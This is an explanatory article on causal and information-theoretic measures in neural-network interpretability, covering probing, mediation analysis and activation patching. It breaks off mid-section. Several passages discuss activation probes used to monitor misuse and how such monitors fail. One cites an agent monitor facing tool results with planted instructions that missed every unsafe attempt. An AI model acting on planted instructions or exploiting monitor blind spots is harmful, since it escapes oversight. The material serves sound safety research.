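# Causal and probabilistic measures in the mechanistic analysis of neural networks

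## How a neural network can be treated as a causal system

Mechanistic analysis, which most researchers call mechanistic interpretability, is the study of which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Training fixes the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, which determine exactly what the network computes for any input. But reading the parameters reveals almost nothing about why a language model answers one request and refuses another, so researchers rely on measurements. Some measurements record associations, such as whether the network's internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests. For others, researchers change the internal state and record what happens to the output. The two kinds of measurement can give conflicting results, and the theory of causation provides the terms for describing how they conflict.

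### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers, each of which takes in numbers and computes new ones. The activation of a part of the network is the number or vector (an ordered list of numbers) that it computes for a given input. A neuron is a single entry in a layer's vector. Unlike the network's parameters, activations change from one input to the next.

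Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token's position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In simplified form, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the work of layer *l* as

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where zₗ₋₁ is the residual stream that enters the layer, aₗ is the output of an attention block and mₗ is the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network. Attention carries information between positions. At each position the attention block draws on the stream there and at every earlier position, and it does so through several attention heads that work side by side. The MLP handles one position at a time. Both blocks add their results to the stream, so a late layer can still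 use what an early layer put there. After the last layer the network converts the stream into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A network's computation graph has a point for every activation and an arrow from each activation to those the network computes directly from it. The arrows never form a loop, because they run from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one. The analyst chooses how much of the network each point represents, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer. A "component" is any such part that someone can study or alter by itself.

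### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables, equations that determine each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the external inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model can be used to make forecasts, predict the effects of interventions, and determine whether claims about what would have happened under different conditions are true, or how probable they are.

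A neural network supplies the variables and the equations ready-made. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a minimal case:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input and comes from outside the model. H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations, Y is the output, and the three functions are the layers. A transformer has many more equations, but in both cases the computation graph is also the causal graph.

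A causal model of a neural network needs a distribution over inputs as well as the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls for stricter statistics in the field, therefore treats the two together as the causal model. The input distribution represents the behaviour under study and might consist of arithmetic prompts or factual questions. Using the same network with two different input distributions gives two causal models with the same equations. Both models give the same output for a given input and a given change to the internals, but two activations may be correlated in one model and not in the other.

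*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as one that replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. The intervention do(H₂ = h) sets H₂ to h regardless of what H₁ would have produced, and the later layers run as usual on that value. The constant may be zero or the activation that the same component had on a different input, in which case the procedure is called activation patching.

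Researchers now apply this approach mostly to large language models, but it is older than they are. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) used a structural causal model to compute the average causal effect of an input neuron on an output neuron. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), the approach spread after Jesse Vig and colleagues published a method in 2020 for scoring the causal importance of neurons and attention heads. The causal model in this work describes the network's arithmetic and does not imply that the network understands causes. McGrath and colleagues expressly decline to claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally.

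### Where probability enters

A network produces the same activations each time it runs on the same input, apart from differences caused by hardware. The probabilities in interpretability papers come from something other than this computation.

The probabilities come mostly from the inputs. The activation H₂ has a distribution because the input X has one, and p(y|h) is the probability of output y among inputs for which the activation is h. A different set of prompts can therefore give a different p(y|h) for the same network.

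Text generation adds another source of randomness, since a language model usually samples its next token from the probabilities it computes. The causal model can treat this randomness as an outside input. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which each token is a fixed function of the preceding text, the model and a set of random numbers. The program adds one random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, tokens appear with exactly the softmax probabilities.

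The last source is the analyst's incomplete knowledge. Nobody can run every possible prompt, so any reported average is estimated from a sample and has sampling error, even when the network is deterministic.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues describe these as seeing, doing and imagining. Evidence from one level generally cannot answer a question at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want interpretability researchers to state their claims in terms of these levels. In *Position*, they illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

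An internal state h is associated with refusal y if p(y|h) differs from p(y). To test for association, an analyst collects prompts, records which ones the model refuses, and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts refusal from the activations at some layer. If the probe succeeds, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal, and later layers may not even use the information. For example, Mueller and colleagues note that a model might refuse because a request is toxic, or because it contains a superficial correlate of toxicity, such as the name of a demographic group. If the two usually occur together in the test prompts, a probe on a layer that encodes only one of them may predict refusals caused by the other.

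In an intervention, the analyst sets the activation h from outside and measures the effect on refusal. The analyst compares p(y|do(h)), the probability of y when h is set this way, with p(y) or with the result of another setting. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show whether other parts of the network could do the same job, or whether the effect would persist against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

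A counterfactual question concerns a single past event, so even a correct answer applies only to that event. For example, after a model has complied with a harmful prompt, one can ask what change to its activations during that run would have made it refuse.

Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, but sampling text from a language model shows the difference. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 1, and ignore all other tokens. "Paris" then has a probability of about 0.73. An intervention that lowers its logit to 1.5 reduces the probability to about 0.62, so "Paris" remains the likelier word. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular run. Suppose that in one run before the intervention, the random numbers added to the logits were 0.3 for "Paris" and 0.9 for "Rome". "Paris" was chosen because its total was higher, 2.3 to 1.9.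 With the same random numbers and the lowered logit, "Rome" would have been chosen, by 1.9 to 1.8. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) hold the noise fixed in this way in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They also point out that two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, because they mix in the noise differently. Since observations and interventions cannot show which model is right, they chose the Gumbel scheme for precedent and simplicity.

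Joshi and colleagues conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional, because activation patching changes a variable without supplying a model of what to hold fixed. That seems too strict for the simplest case. If the analyst has the prompt and measures logits instead of sampled words, there is no hidden noise to infer, so rerunning the prompt with the altered activation gives the counterfactual. Their argument is stronger when the output is sampled, and strongest when the claim is about a concept such as "honesty" instead of a particular vector, because no one has equations for the concept.

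Loose wording is common. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues marked 186 claims and found that about half could be read as stronger causal claims than their methods support. They judged each claim's causal level partly by its verb ("encodes", "mediates"), so these claims are ambiguously worded but not necessarily wrong.

### A coin and its two copies

A unit's value can always match a network's output even if intervening on that unit has no effect on the output. In a toy example, the input C is a fair coin, 0 or 1, and two internal units copy it, so A = C and B = C. The output is Y = A, so no arrow leads from B to Y.

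When this network runs without intervention, its four values always agree. Before looking at any unit, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about Y, the same as for a fair coin flip. Observing either A or B removes that uncertainty, so each unit carries one bit of information about Y, and a probe on either predicts Y without error. The difference between A and B appears only when someone sets their values directly.

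| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Information about Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of the best probe for Y | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that Y = 1 on runs where the unit happens to be 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting the unit to 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting the unit to 0 | 0 | ½ |

Flipping A in any run flips the output, but flipping B does not change it. In the notation above, p(Y=1|B=1) is 1, while p(Y=1|do(B=1)) is ½, the same as the probability that Y=1 without any intervention.

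The discrepancy arises because the coin, C, is a common cause of B and Y. It determines B directly and Y through A. Statisticians call this confounding. Setting B by hand cuts the arrow from C to B, which removes the correlation between B and Y.

More observation would not help. Rewiring the network so that Y = B would produce the same records, even though Y would now be computed from B instead of A. The analyst also cannot compare runs in which A is the same and B differs, because there are none. Observation could do better if B were an imperfect copy that was wrong one time in ten. B would then carry only about 0.53 bits about Y, and would add nothing for someone who already knew A. But that inference depends on having recorded A, and in a large network the analyst may not know which of many thousands of activations plays A's role.

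*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a variant in which interventions can also mislead. A and B again both copy the input, but the output is now 1 if either of them is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still copies the input, and the same holds for B. An analyst who only set units to 0, one at a time, would conclude that neither mattered. But setting A to 1 changes the output when the input is 0. A unit's effect therefore depends on which value replaced which and on what the rest of the network was doing.

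### Estimands and estimators

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the analyst's question, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. In the coin network, one estimand is the accuracy of the best possible probe on B, which is 100%. Another is the change in the probability that Y = 1 when an intervention switches B from 0 to 1, which is zero. Both values are correct, but it is a mistake to report the probe's accuracy as a measure of B's effect on Y.

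Sampling error is a separate problem. If we set B to 1 in ten runs, Y may well equal 1 in seven of them, which would suggest an effect where there is none. A thousand runs would bring the estimate close to ½, but no number of runs would make the probe's accuracy a measure of B's effect.

For a real network, a complete estimand specifies the inputs, the interventions and the score. Asiaee writes it as the mean of a score between 0 and 1, taken over inputs drawn from one stated distribution and interventions drawn from another. Changing either distribution changes the estimand. For instance, an explanation can be tested under mild disturbance by swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1, or under severe disturbance by raising that probability to 0.5. A high score on the first test is little evidence of a high score on the second.

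The natural estimator is the average over n independent draws. A standard bound due to Hoeffding gives the sample size that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the true mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 draws, and to within 0.01 takes 18,445. The bound assumes that the analyst fixes n in advance, so it does not cover someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. It also takes the estimand as given. Identifiability is the separate question of whether the available evidence could single out one answer even with unlimited data.

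### What makes networks good subjects

McGrath and colleagues observe that the difficulties of causal analysis are almost reversed in a neural network. The analyst knows the complete causal model, down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. In medicine or economics, researchers are still trying to find the causal model. They see only a few variables, measure them with error, and can seldom repeat an event with one thing changed. With a network, the analyst can run the same prompt a thousand times, altering a different activation each time, and no run affects the next. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, and infer that claims about network structure should meet the highest standard of experimental testing. Analysts can also easily build a comparison case, such as a network of the same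 design with random parameters, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

The low-level causal facts are not in doubt, and one could list every multiplication that led to a given output. The list would be accurate but useless to a reader, because its numbers, apart from the inputs and outputs, have no evident meaning. Analysts want a much shorter account that a person can follow and that still gets the causes right. Even with full access to the network, they still have to work out which units this account should mention. McGrath and colleagues, working on a model with 7 billion parameters, intervened on whole layers but acknowledged that layers were probably too coarse. Mueller and colleagues survey the alternatives, from single neurons and attention heads to directions in activation space that involve many neurons, and find advantages and drawbacks in each.

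## The case for correlational and information-theoretic measures

Researchers can learn a good deal about a network by recording its activations without changing them. One run per input yields every activation, and each recorded state is one the network actually reaches, whereas a value set by hand may be one that no prompt would produce. However, recordings alone cannot always show which units cause the output. In the coin network, they could not distinguish unit A, which determined the output, from unit B, which merely copied the same coin. Whether that ambiguity matters depends on the question.

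### Monitoring a deployed model

The difference between A and B doesn't matter to someone who only wants a warning, because an alarm wired to either one would go off exactly when the output was 1.

Companies that screen requests for misuse are in a similar position. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The simplest kind of probe they tested gives a prompt of n tokens the score

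s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j in one middle layer and w is a vector of learned weights. The system can act on any prompt whose score passes a threshold. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the only extra cost is this small sum. The best probes were about as accurate as a Gemini model prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe handed its least certain 8% of cases to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since put misuse probes into Gemini. *Beyond Linear Probes* reports a similar advantage from preliminary tests, in which *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compared probes with much larger language models used as monitors.

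Prediction can also fail. Kramár's team found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of harmless tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent whose tool results contain planted instructions. The monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed all 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. False alarms also become more likely in longer tasks. If each safe step independently has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, ten safe steps have a 40% chance of setting it off at least once.

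An analyst can find and fix most of these faults with better data and thresholds, without learning anything about mechanism. The exception is a monitor that relies on a copy. The monitor fails if new inputs or an attacker break the link between B and the coin, and the analyst could not have detected this risk from the earlier records.

### Explanations as descriptive statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a more general defence. They treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, just as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. Formally, an explanation is a rule F(f, D, x) that takes a function f, a distribution D over inputs and, optionally, a particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers. Error rates, fairness measures, derivatives and probes all fit this definition.

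Economists use both the mean and the median to describe an income distribution. They know which questions each one answers, and don't treat either as the true explanation. Bordt and his co-authors want the same for explanations of neural networks. In their sense, a statistic has an "interpretation" if it makes an intuitive concept precise and its relation to that concept is clear. Many popular methods fail this test. Feature attribution methods, for example, are supposed to show which parts of an input were important, but they give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

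Probe accuracy meets this standard fairly well. It estimates how often a classifier of a certain type, given these activations, would identify a concept on inputs like these. People misinterpret it when they treat it as the answer to a different question, as they do when they take a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true. By this argument, a number can be useful without revealing a mechanism. The argument doesn't favour observation over intervention, however, since the definition also covers explanations that work by disturbing the input.

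### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy is a crude score. In Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues' *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a probe for named entities scored 93.5% on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a probe that assigns the right answer a probability of 51% scores the same as one that assigns it 99%.

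Mutual information deals with both problems. If U(Y) is the uncertainty about a concept Y in bits (its entropy), and U(Y|h) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known, then

I(h; Y) = U(Y) − U(Y|h)

A probe that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound on the mutual information between an activation and a concept. Suppose Y is a balanced yes-or-no concept, so it has one bit of uncertainty, and the probe's average log loss on a very large test set is 0.3 bits. The activation then carries at least 0.7 bits about Y.

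Mutual information is poorly suited to measuring what a deterministic network computes. An activation h is a fixed function of the input, so it cannot contain anything about Y that the input lacks. Gao writes this as I(Y; h | O) = 0, where O is everything the network was given. Each layer can only preserve or lose information about Y, so mutual information with Y is highest at the input. It therefore does not increase when the network turns tokens into an explicit representation of a property such as sentiment.

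If the input and an activation both vary continuously, the information between them is infinite, because the input determines all of the activation's infinitely many digits. Researchers can get a finite number by sorting activations into bins or adding noise, but the result then depends on their choice of bin width or noise level as much as on the network. Each halving of the bin width adds about one bit. For a normally distributed activation with a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 3.3 bits, and noise of 0.01 gives 6.6.

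Text is discrete, so the mutual information between a language model's input and its activations is finite, but it is no more helpful than an infinite value. If there are 1,024 equally likely prompts, any layer that gives each prompt a different activation carries exactly 10 bits about which prompt it was, and a layer with random weights would usually do the same.

Usable information avoids these problems by restricting the probes used to read the activation. The analyst picks a family of probes, such as all linear classifiers, and measures how much access to the activation reduces the lowest log loss that any probe in the family can achieve when predicting a variable Y. Suppose an activation consists of two independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The full mutual information between the activation and Y is one bit. The usable information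 for linear classifiers is zero, because none achieves a lower log loss than assigning probability one half to each value of Y. If the next layer computes the exclusive-or and stores it as a single number, usable information rises to one bit, although no new information has entered the network. Usable information can therefore reflect computation, but it depends on the probe family the analyst chose, and the network's later layers may read the activation differently.

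Description length also depends on how many examples a probe needs, not only on its final accuracy. Sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations takes 1,000 bits without a probe. With one, the sender can encode each label using a probe trained on the labels already sent, so that well-predicted labels take very few bits. Suppose that probes on two layers both reach 99% accuracy, one after 50 examples and the other after 800, and that each can only guess until then. The first layer's labels take about 127 bits and the second's about 816, even though the two probes have the same final accuracy.

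### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

These measures treat an activation as a single source. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, asks how two sources share their information about a target. It splits the total into redundant information (available from either source), information unique to each source, and synergistic information (available only from both together):

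I(Y; X₁) = Red + Unq₁

I(Y; X₂) = Red + Unq₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

Exclusive-or is the standard example of synergy, and the coin network is the opposite extreme. In exclusive-or, knowing one input doesn't reduce uncertainty about the output, but the two inputs together determine it.

| Information about Y, in bits | Exclusive-or of two fair bits | Units A and B, copies of one coin |
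|---|---|---|
| From the first source alone | 0 | 1 |
| From the second source alone | 0 | 1 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to either source | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0 |

In these two cases the equations have only one solution, provided that no part can be negative. Usually they have more than one, because there are three equations and four unknowns, so someone has to supply a definition of redundancy. When the target is a pair of independent bits, one from each source, Williams and Beer's definition gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the sources have nothing in common. One would expect each source to contribute one unique bit. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 rival approaches and find no consensus. Some of the properties that researchers want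 from a definition are incompatible, so no measure can have them all.

The decomposition is probabilistic, not causal. Its quantities all come from the joint distribution of sources and target, and Liardi and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce equivalent distributions, as the coin network and its rewired version do. A finding of synergy therefore means that two sources predict the target better together, but not that the network combines them, unless the analyst has set their values by intervention.

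### Synergy in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to attention heads. They gave models prompts from six categories, such as grammar correction and simple arithmetic, and had them generate 100 tokens. At each token they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head. For every pair of heads, they measured how well the two current values predicted the two next values, and split this information into 16 parts. They kept the part that is synergistic at both steps and the part that is redundant at both. They averaged each part over all of a head's pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks.

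Heads in the middle layers came out as mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern held in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model where the units were "experts" (blocks that the model switches on selectively). In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged during training.

The evidence so far is observational, and the target is the heads' own next values, which may have little to do with what the model writes. The team therefore intervened by switching off heads in order of synergy. This changed the models' output probabilities more than switching them off in random order, with five random orders used for comparison. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to random heads, and adding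 it to redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

The fine-tuning results are more striking. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads, with five runs per condition. Updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than updating a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0). With supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked solutions, there was no significant difference. Because these gaps are measured relative to the variation between runs, a modest gain in accuracy can look large. The results also come from only one small model.

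It's also unclear whether synergy explains the result. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, but the comparison groups were random heads and redundant heads. Middle-layer heads with low synergy might have done just as well. Reducing each head's output to its length is another concern, since two vectors of equal length can encode quite different things. Still, the study's approach is sensible, because it picks out candidates with an observational measure that needs little compute and then tests them with interventions.

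In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (October 2026), Halder, Zhang and Dutta used the same idea to find repetition in the reasoning that models write before answering. If a problem asks for 3x + 2y, a step that computes 3x and a step that computes 2y are synergistic, because neither gives the answer alone. A step that repeats an earlier calculation is redundant. To get enough data, they had a language model write up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers and the same steps. A separate small model turned the text into vectors, which they sorted into ten clusters. They flagged a step as repetitive when its redundant information exceeded both its unique and its synergistic information by a large enough margin.

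The method was right 61.9% of the time on a benchmark with human-readable labels for redundant steps, compared with 51.6% for a simple comparison of text similarity, so it is an improvement but not a reliable detector. Three variables with ten clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations, which is a lot to estimate from about 50 examples. The choice of clusters also affects the results. In one problem, going from 10 to 20 clusters raised the synergy at one step from 0.12 to 0.34. The paper also reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between repetitiveness and the length of the reasoning on grade-school problems. Some of that correlation comes from the scoring method, which counts the repetitive steps in a whole solution, because longer solutions tend to have more steps to count. The method uses only the text, so it provides no information about the model's activations.

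### Decodable does not mean used

The main objection to all these measures is that a network may contain information without using it. The first version of this objection was that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. Random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random one "selectivity".

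Using representations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. On random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%, so the neural network's high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels, can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy, but its second layer gave higher selectivity.

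*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that there is nothing wrong with a probe that memorises well, and recommends more complex probes. This is reasonable for estimating full mutual information, but much less so for finding what a simple reader could extract. The choice of criterion may matter little in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with an information-theoretic criterion on English, French and Spanish text, and found that both largely identified the same probes as best.

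Control tasks cannot show whether later layers use the information. Elazar's team developed amnesic probing to test this by erasing a concept from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They trained a linear classifier to find the concept in BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

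In the clearest case, a probe detected whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing. Yet erasing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.1% to 94%. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its predictions did not depend on them at this point. Erasing coarse parts of speech cut accuracy to 61.9%, while the random control left it at 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy after erasure, though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

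More recent studies find the same gap in other settings. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could decode three variables from transformers trained on sequences of brackets, but that the models used only one, the most recent unclosed bracket. The evidence is a little uneven, since the test for that variable blocked an attention connection and the tests for the other two erased directions. Decoding can also mislead about whether a variable helps or hurts performance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small model that did worse than chance when a name was repeated. If the direction that encoded the repetition had caused the errors, removing it should have improved accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.230 as the removal was made stronger.

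Whether information can be decoded from a network and whether the network uses it are different estimands, as with unit B, so decodability should not be treated as evidence of use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that probes can succeed even on networks with random weights.

Even Elazar's team treats probing as a first step, because a network cannot use information that its activations lack. Probing can therefore narrow the search before researchers run more demanding interventions, although a failed linear probe rules out only a linear encoding.

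Erasure is also imprecise. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar's team removed 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions harmed performance nearly as much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the random control did more harm than the erasure for two of three properties. They then tried two other, more precise methods, which removed only 41 directions for grammatical relations. The estimated drop in performance from losing this information shrank from 85 percentage points to 15 with one method and 7 with the other. Erasure still had more effect than the random control, since removing 41 random directions did almost no harm, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the method.

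Correlational measures can also be refined to come closer to finding what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's weights changed 6.1% of the model's true-or-false answers, against 1% for random features. Removing the 16 that contributed most to the probe's scores, a measure that also accounts for how active each feature is, changed 17.6%. Both selections used only the probe and recorded activations, but the researchers needed an intervention to show that the second was better.

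## The case for measuring the effects of interventions

Many interpretability researchers use interventions to define importance as well as to check probe results. On their view, a component matters to the degree that changing it changes the output, so unit B in the coin network doesn't matter at all, however well it predicts.

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who, as Mueller and colleagues recount, proposed in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if the effect would have occurred with the cause and would not have occurred without it. In a neural network, either of these conditions can hold without the other, so an experiment that checks only one can give the wrong impression of a component.

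### Total, direct and indirect effects

When a prompt changes, nearly every activation in the network changes with it. Mediation analysis measures how much of the resulting change in output passes through one component, which statisticians call the mediator. Pearl gave the definitions that interpretability researchers now use in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). He took one of them from the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who had called it the "pure" direct effect in 1992, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

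Let x be a prompt and x_corr an altered, or "corrupted", version of it. M(x) is the component's activation on x. Y(x, m) is a score of the output, such as the difference between two logits, when the network runs on x with the component set to m. Then

total effect = Y(x_corr, M(x_corr)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural direct effect = Y(x_corr, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x_corr)) − Y(x, M(x))

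The analyst measures the direct effect by changing the prompt while holding the component at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the analyst keeps the old prompt and gives the component the value it would have had on the new one. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the component only takes values that the system produces. The analyst can also measure a controlled direct effect by holding the component at one chosen value, such as zero, for both prompts.

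The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, because the drug causes headaches. The drug works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing either. The patient recovers when given the drug, so the total effect is 1, but the direct effect (the drug without aspirin) and the indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are both 0. If either medicine were enough by itself, both effects would be 1 and would sum to 2. Reporting that some percentage of an effect "passes through" an attention head can therefore be misleading, because it suggests that the rest must pass through other parts.

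In linear systems, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. For nonlinear systems, Pearl proved that the total effect of changing x to x_corr equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. This follows from making the change in two steps. The first switches only the component to its new value, which gives the indirect effect. The second switches everything else while the component keeps its new value, which gives the direct effect of going from x_corr back to x, with its sign reversed.

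### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is the usual way of measuring an indirect effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and a score, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
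2. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the score.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Everything after that component runs as usual.
5. Subtract the score in step 3 from the score in step 4, and repeat for the other components.

With the Colosseum prompt as x and the Louvre prompt as x_corr, the result is

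S = Y(x, M(x_corr)) − Y(x, M(x))

which is the natural indirect effect. Suppose the score is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −3 on the Louvre prompt, and that patching one MLP brings the Colosseum score down to 1. Then S is −3, compared with a total effect of −7. Some researchers subtract the other way round, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does, so that a component that supports the right answer gets a positive score.

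To describe a behaviour rather than a single prompt, a researcher averages S over many pairs, but the average can hide a lot of variation across inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean.

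The choice of prompt pair determines which components patching can identify. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates components that represent the language. Neither reveals components that do the same thing on both prompts, even if they are essential. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda describe a pair of prompts that ask which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between them will not reveal a component that prepares the model to name a country, because the model needs it for both prompts. Analysts can find such components by ablation instead, replacing the activation with zero or an average, although the choice of replacement value can change the result.

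Ordinary patching also doesn't show the route by which a head affects the output. Head A may act through head B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Path patching can separate these cases because it sends the altered activation only to the targets that the analyst selects. Pearl's paper also contains this principle. It defines the effect along a path by feeding new values into the equations on that path and old values into all the others.

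### An early study of gender bias

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large application of mediation analysis to language models. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the calculation well. The paper studied gender bias in the GPT-2 family. After "The nurse said that", the example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, about 93 in this example. Over 2,873 prompts about professions, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect came from training.

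They then looked for the components responsible, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and changing the attention patterns of just 10 had as large an indirect effect as changing all 144. Many heads reduced the effect, so the strongest ten could match the total even if the other 134 also had effects that partly cancelled out.

Two other results were reassuring. The sum of the heads' separate effects came within about 11% of their joint effect. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised the team because the model is nonlinear. In other behaviours, however, components depend on each other much more.

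### Circuits and how to test them

A ranking of components does not show whether the top ones could produce the behaviour together. To find out, researchers propose a circuit, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

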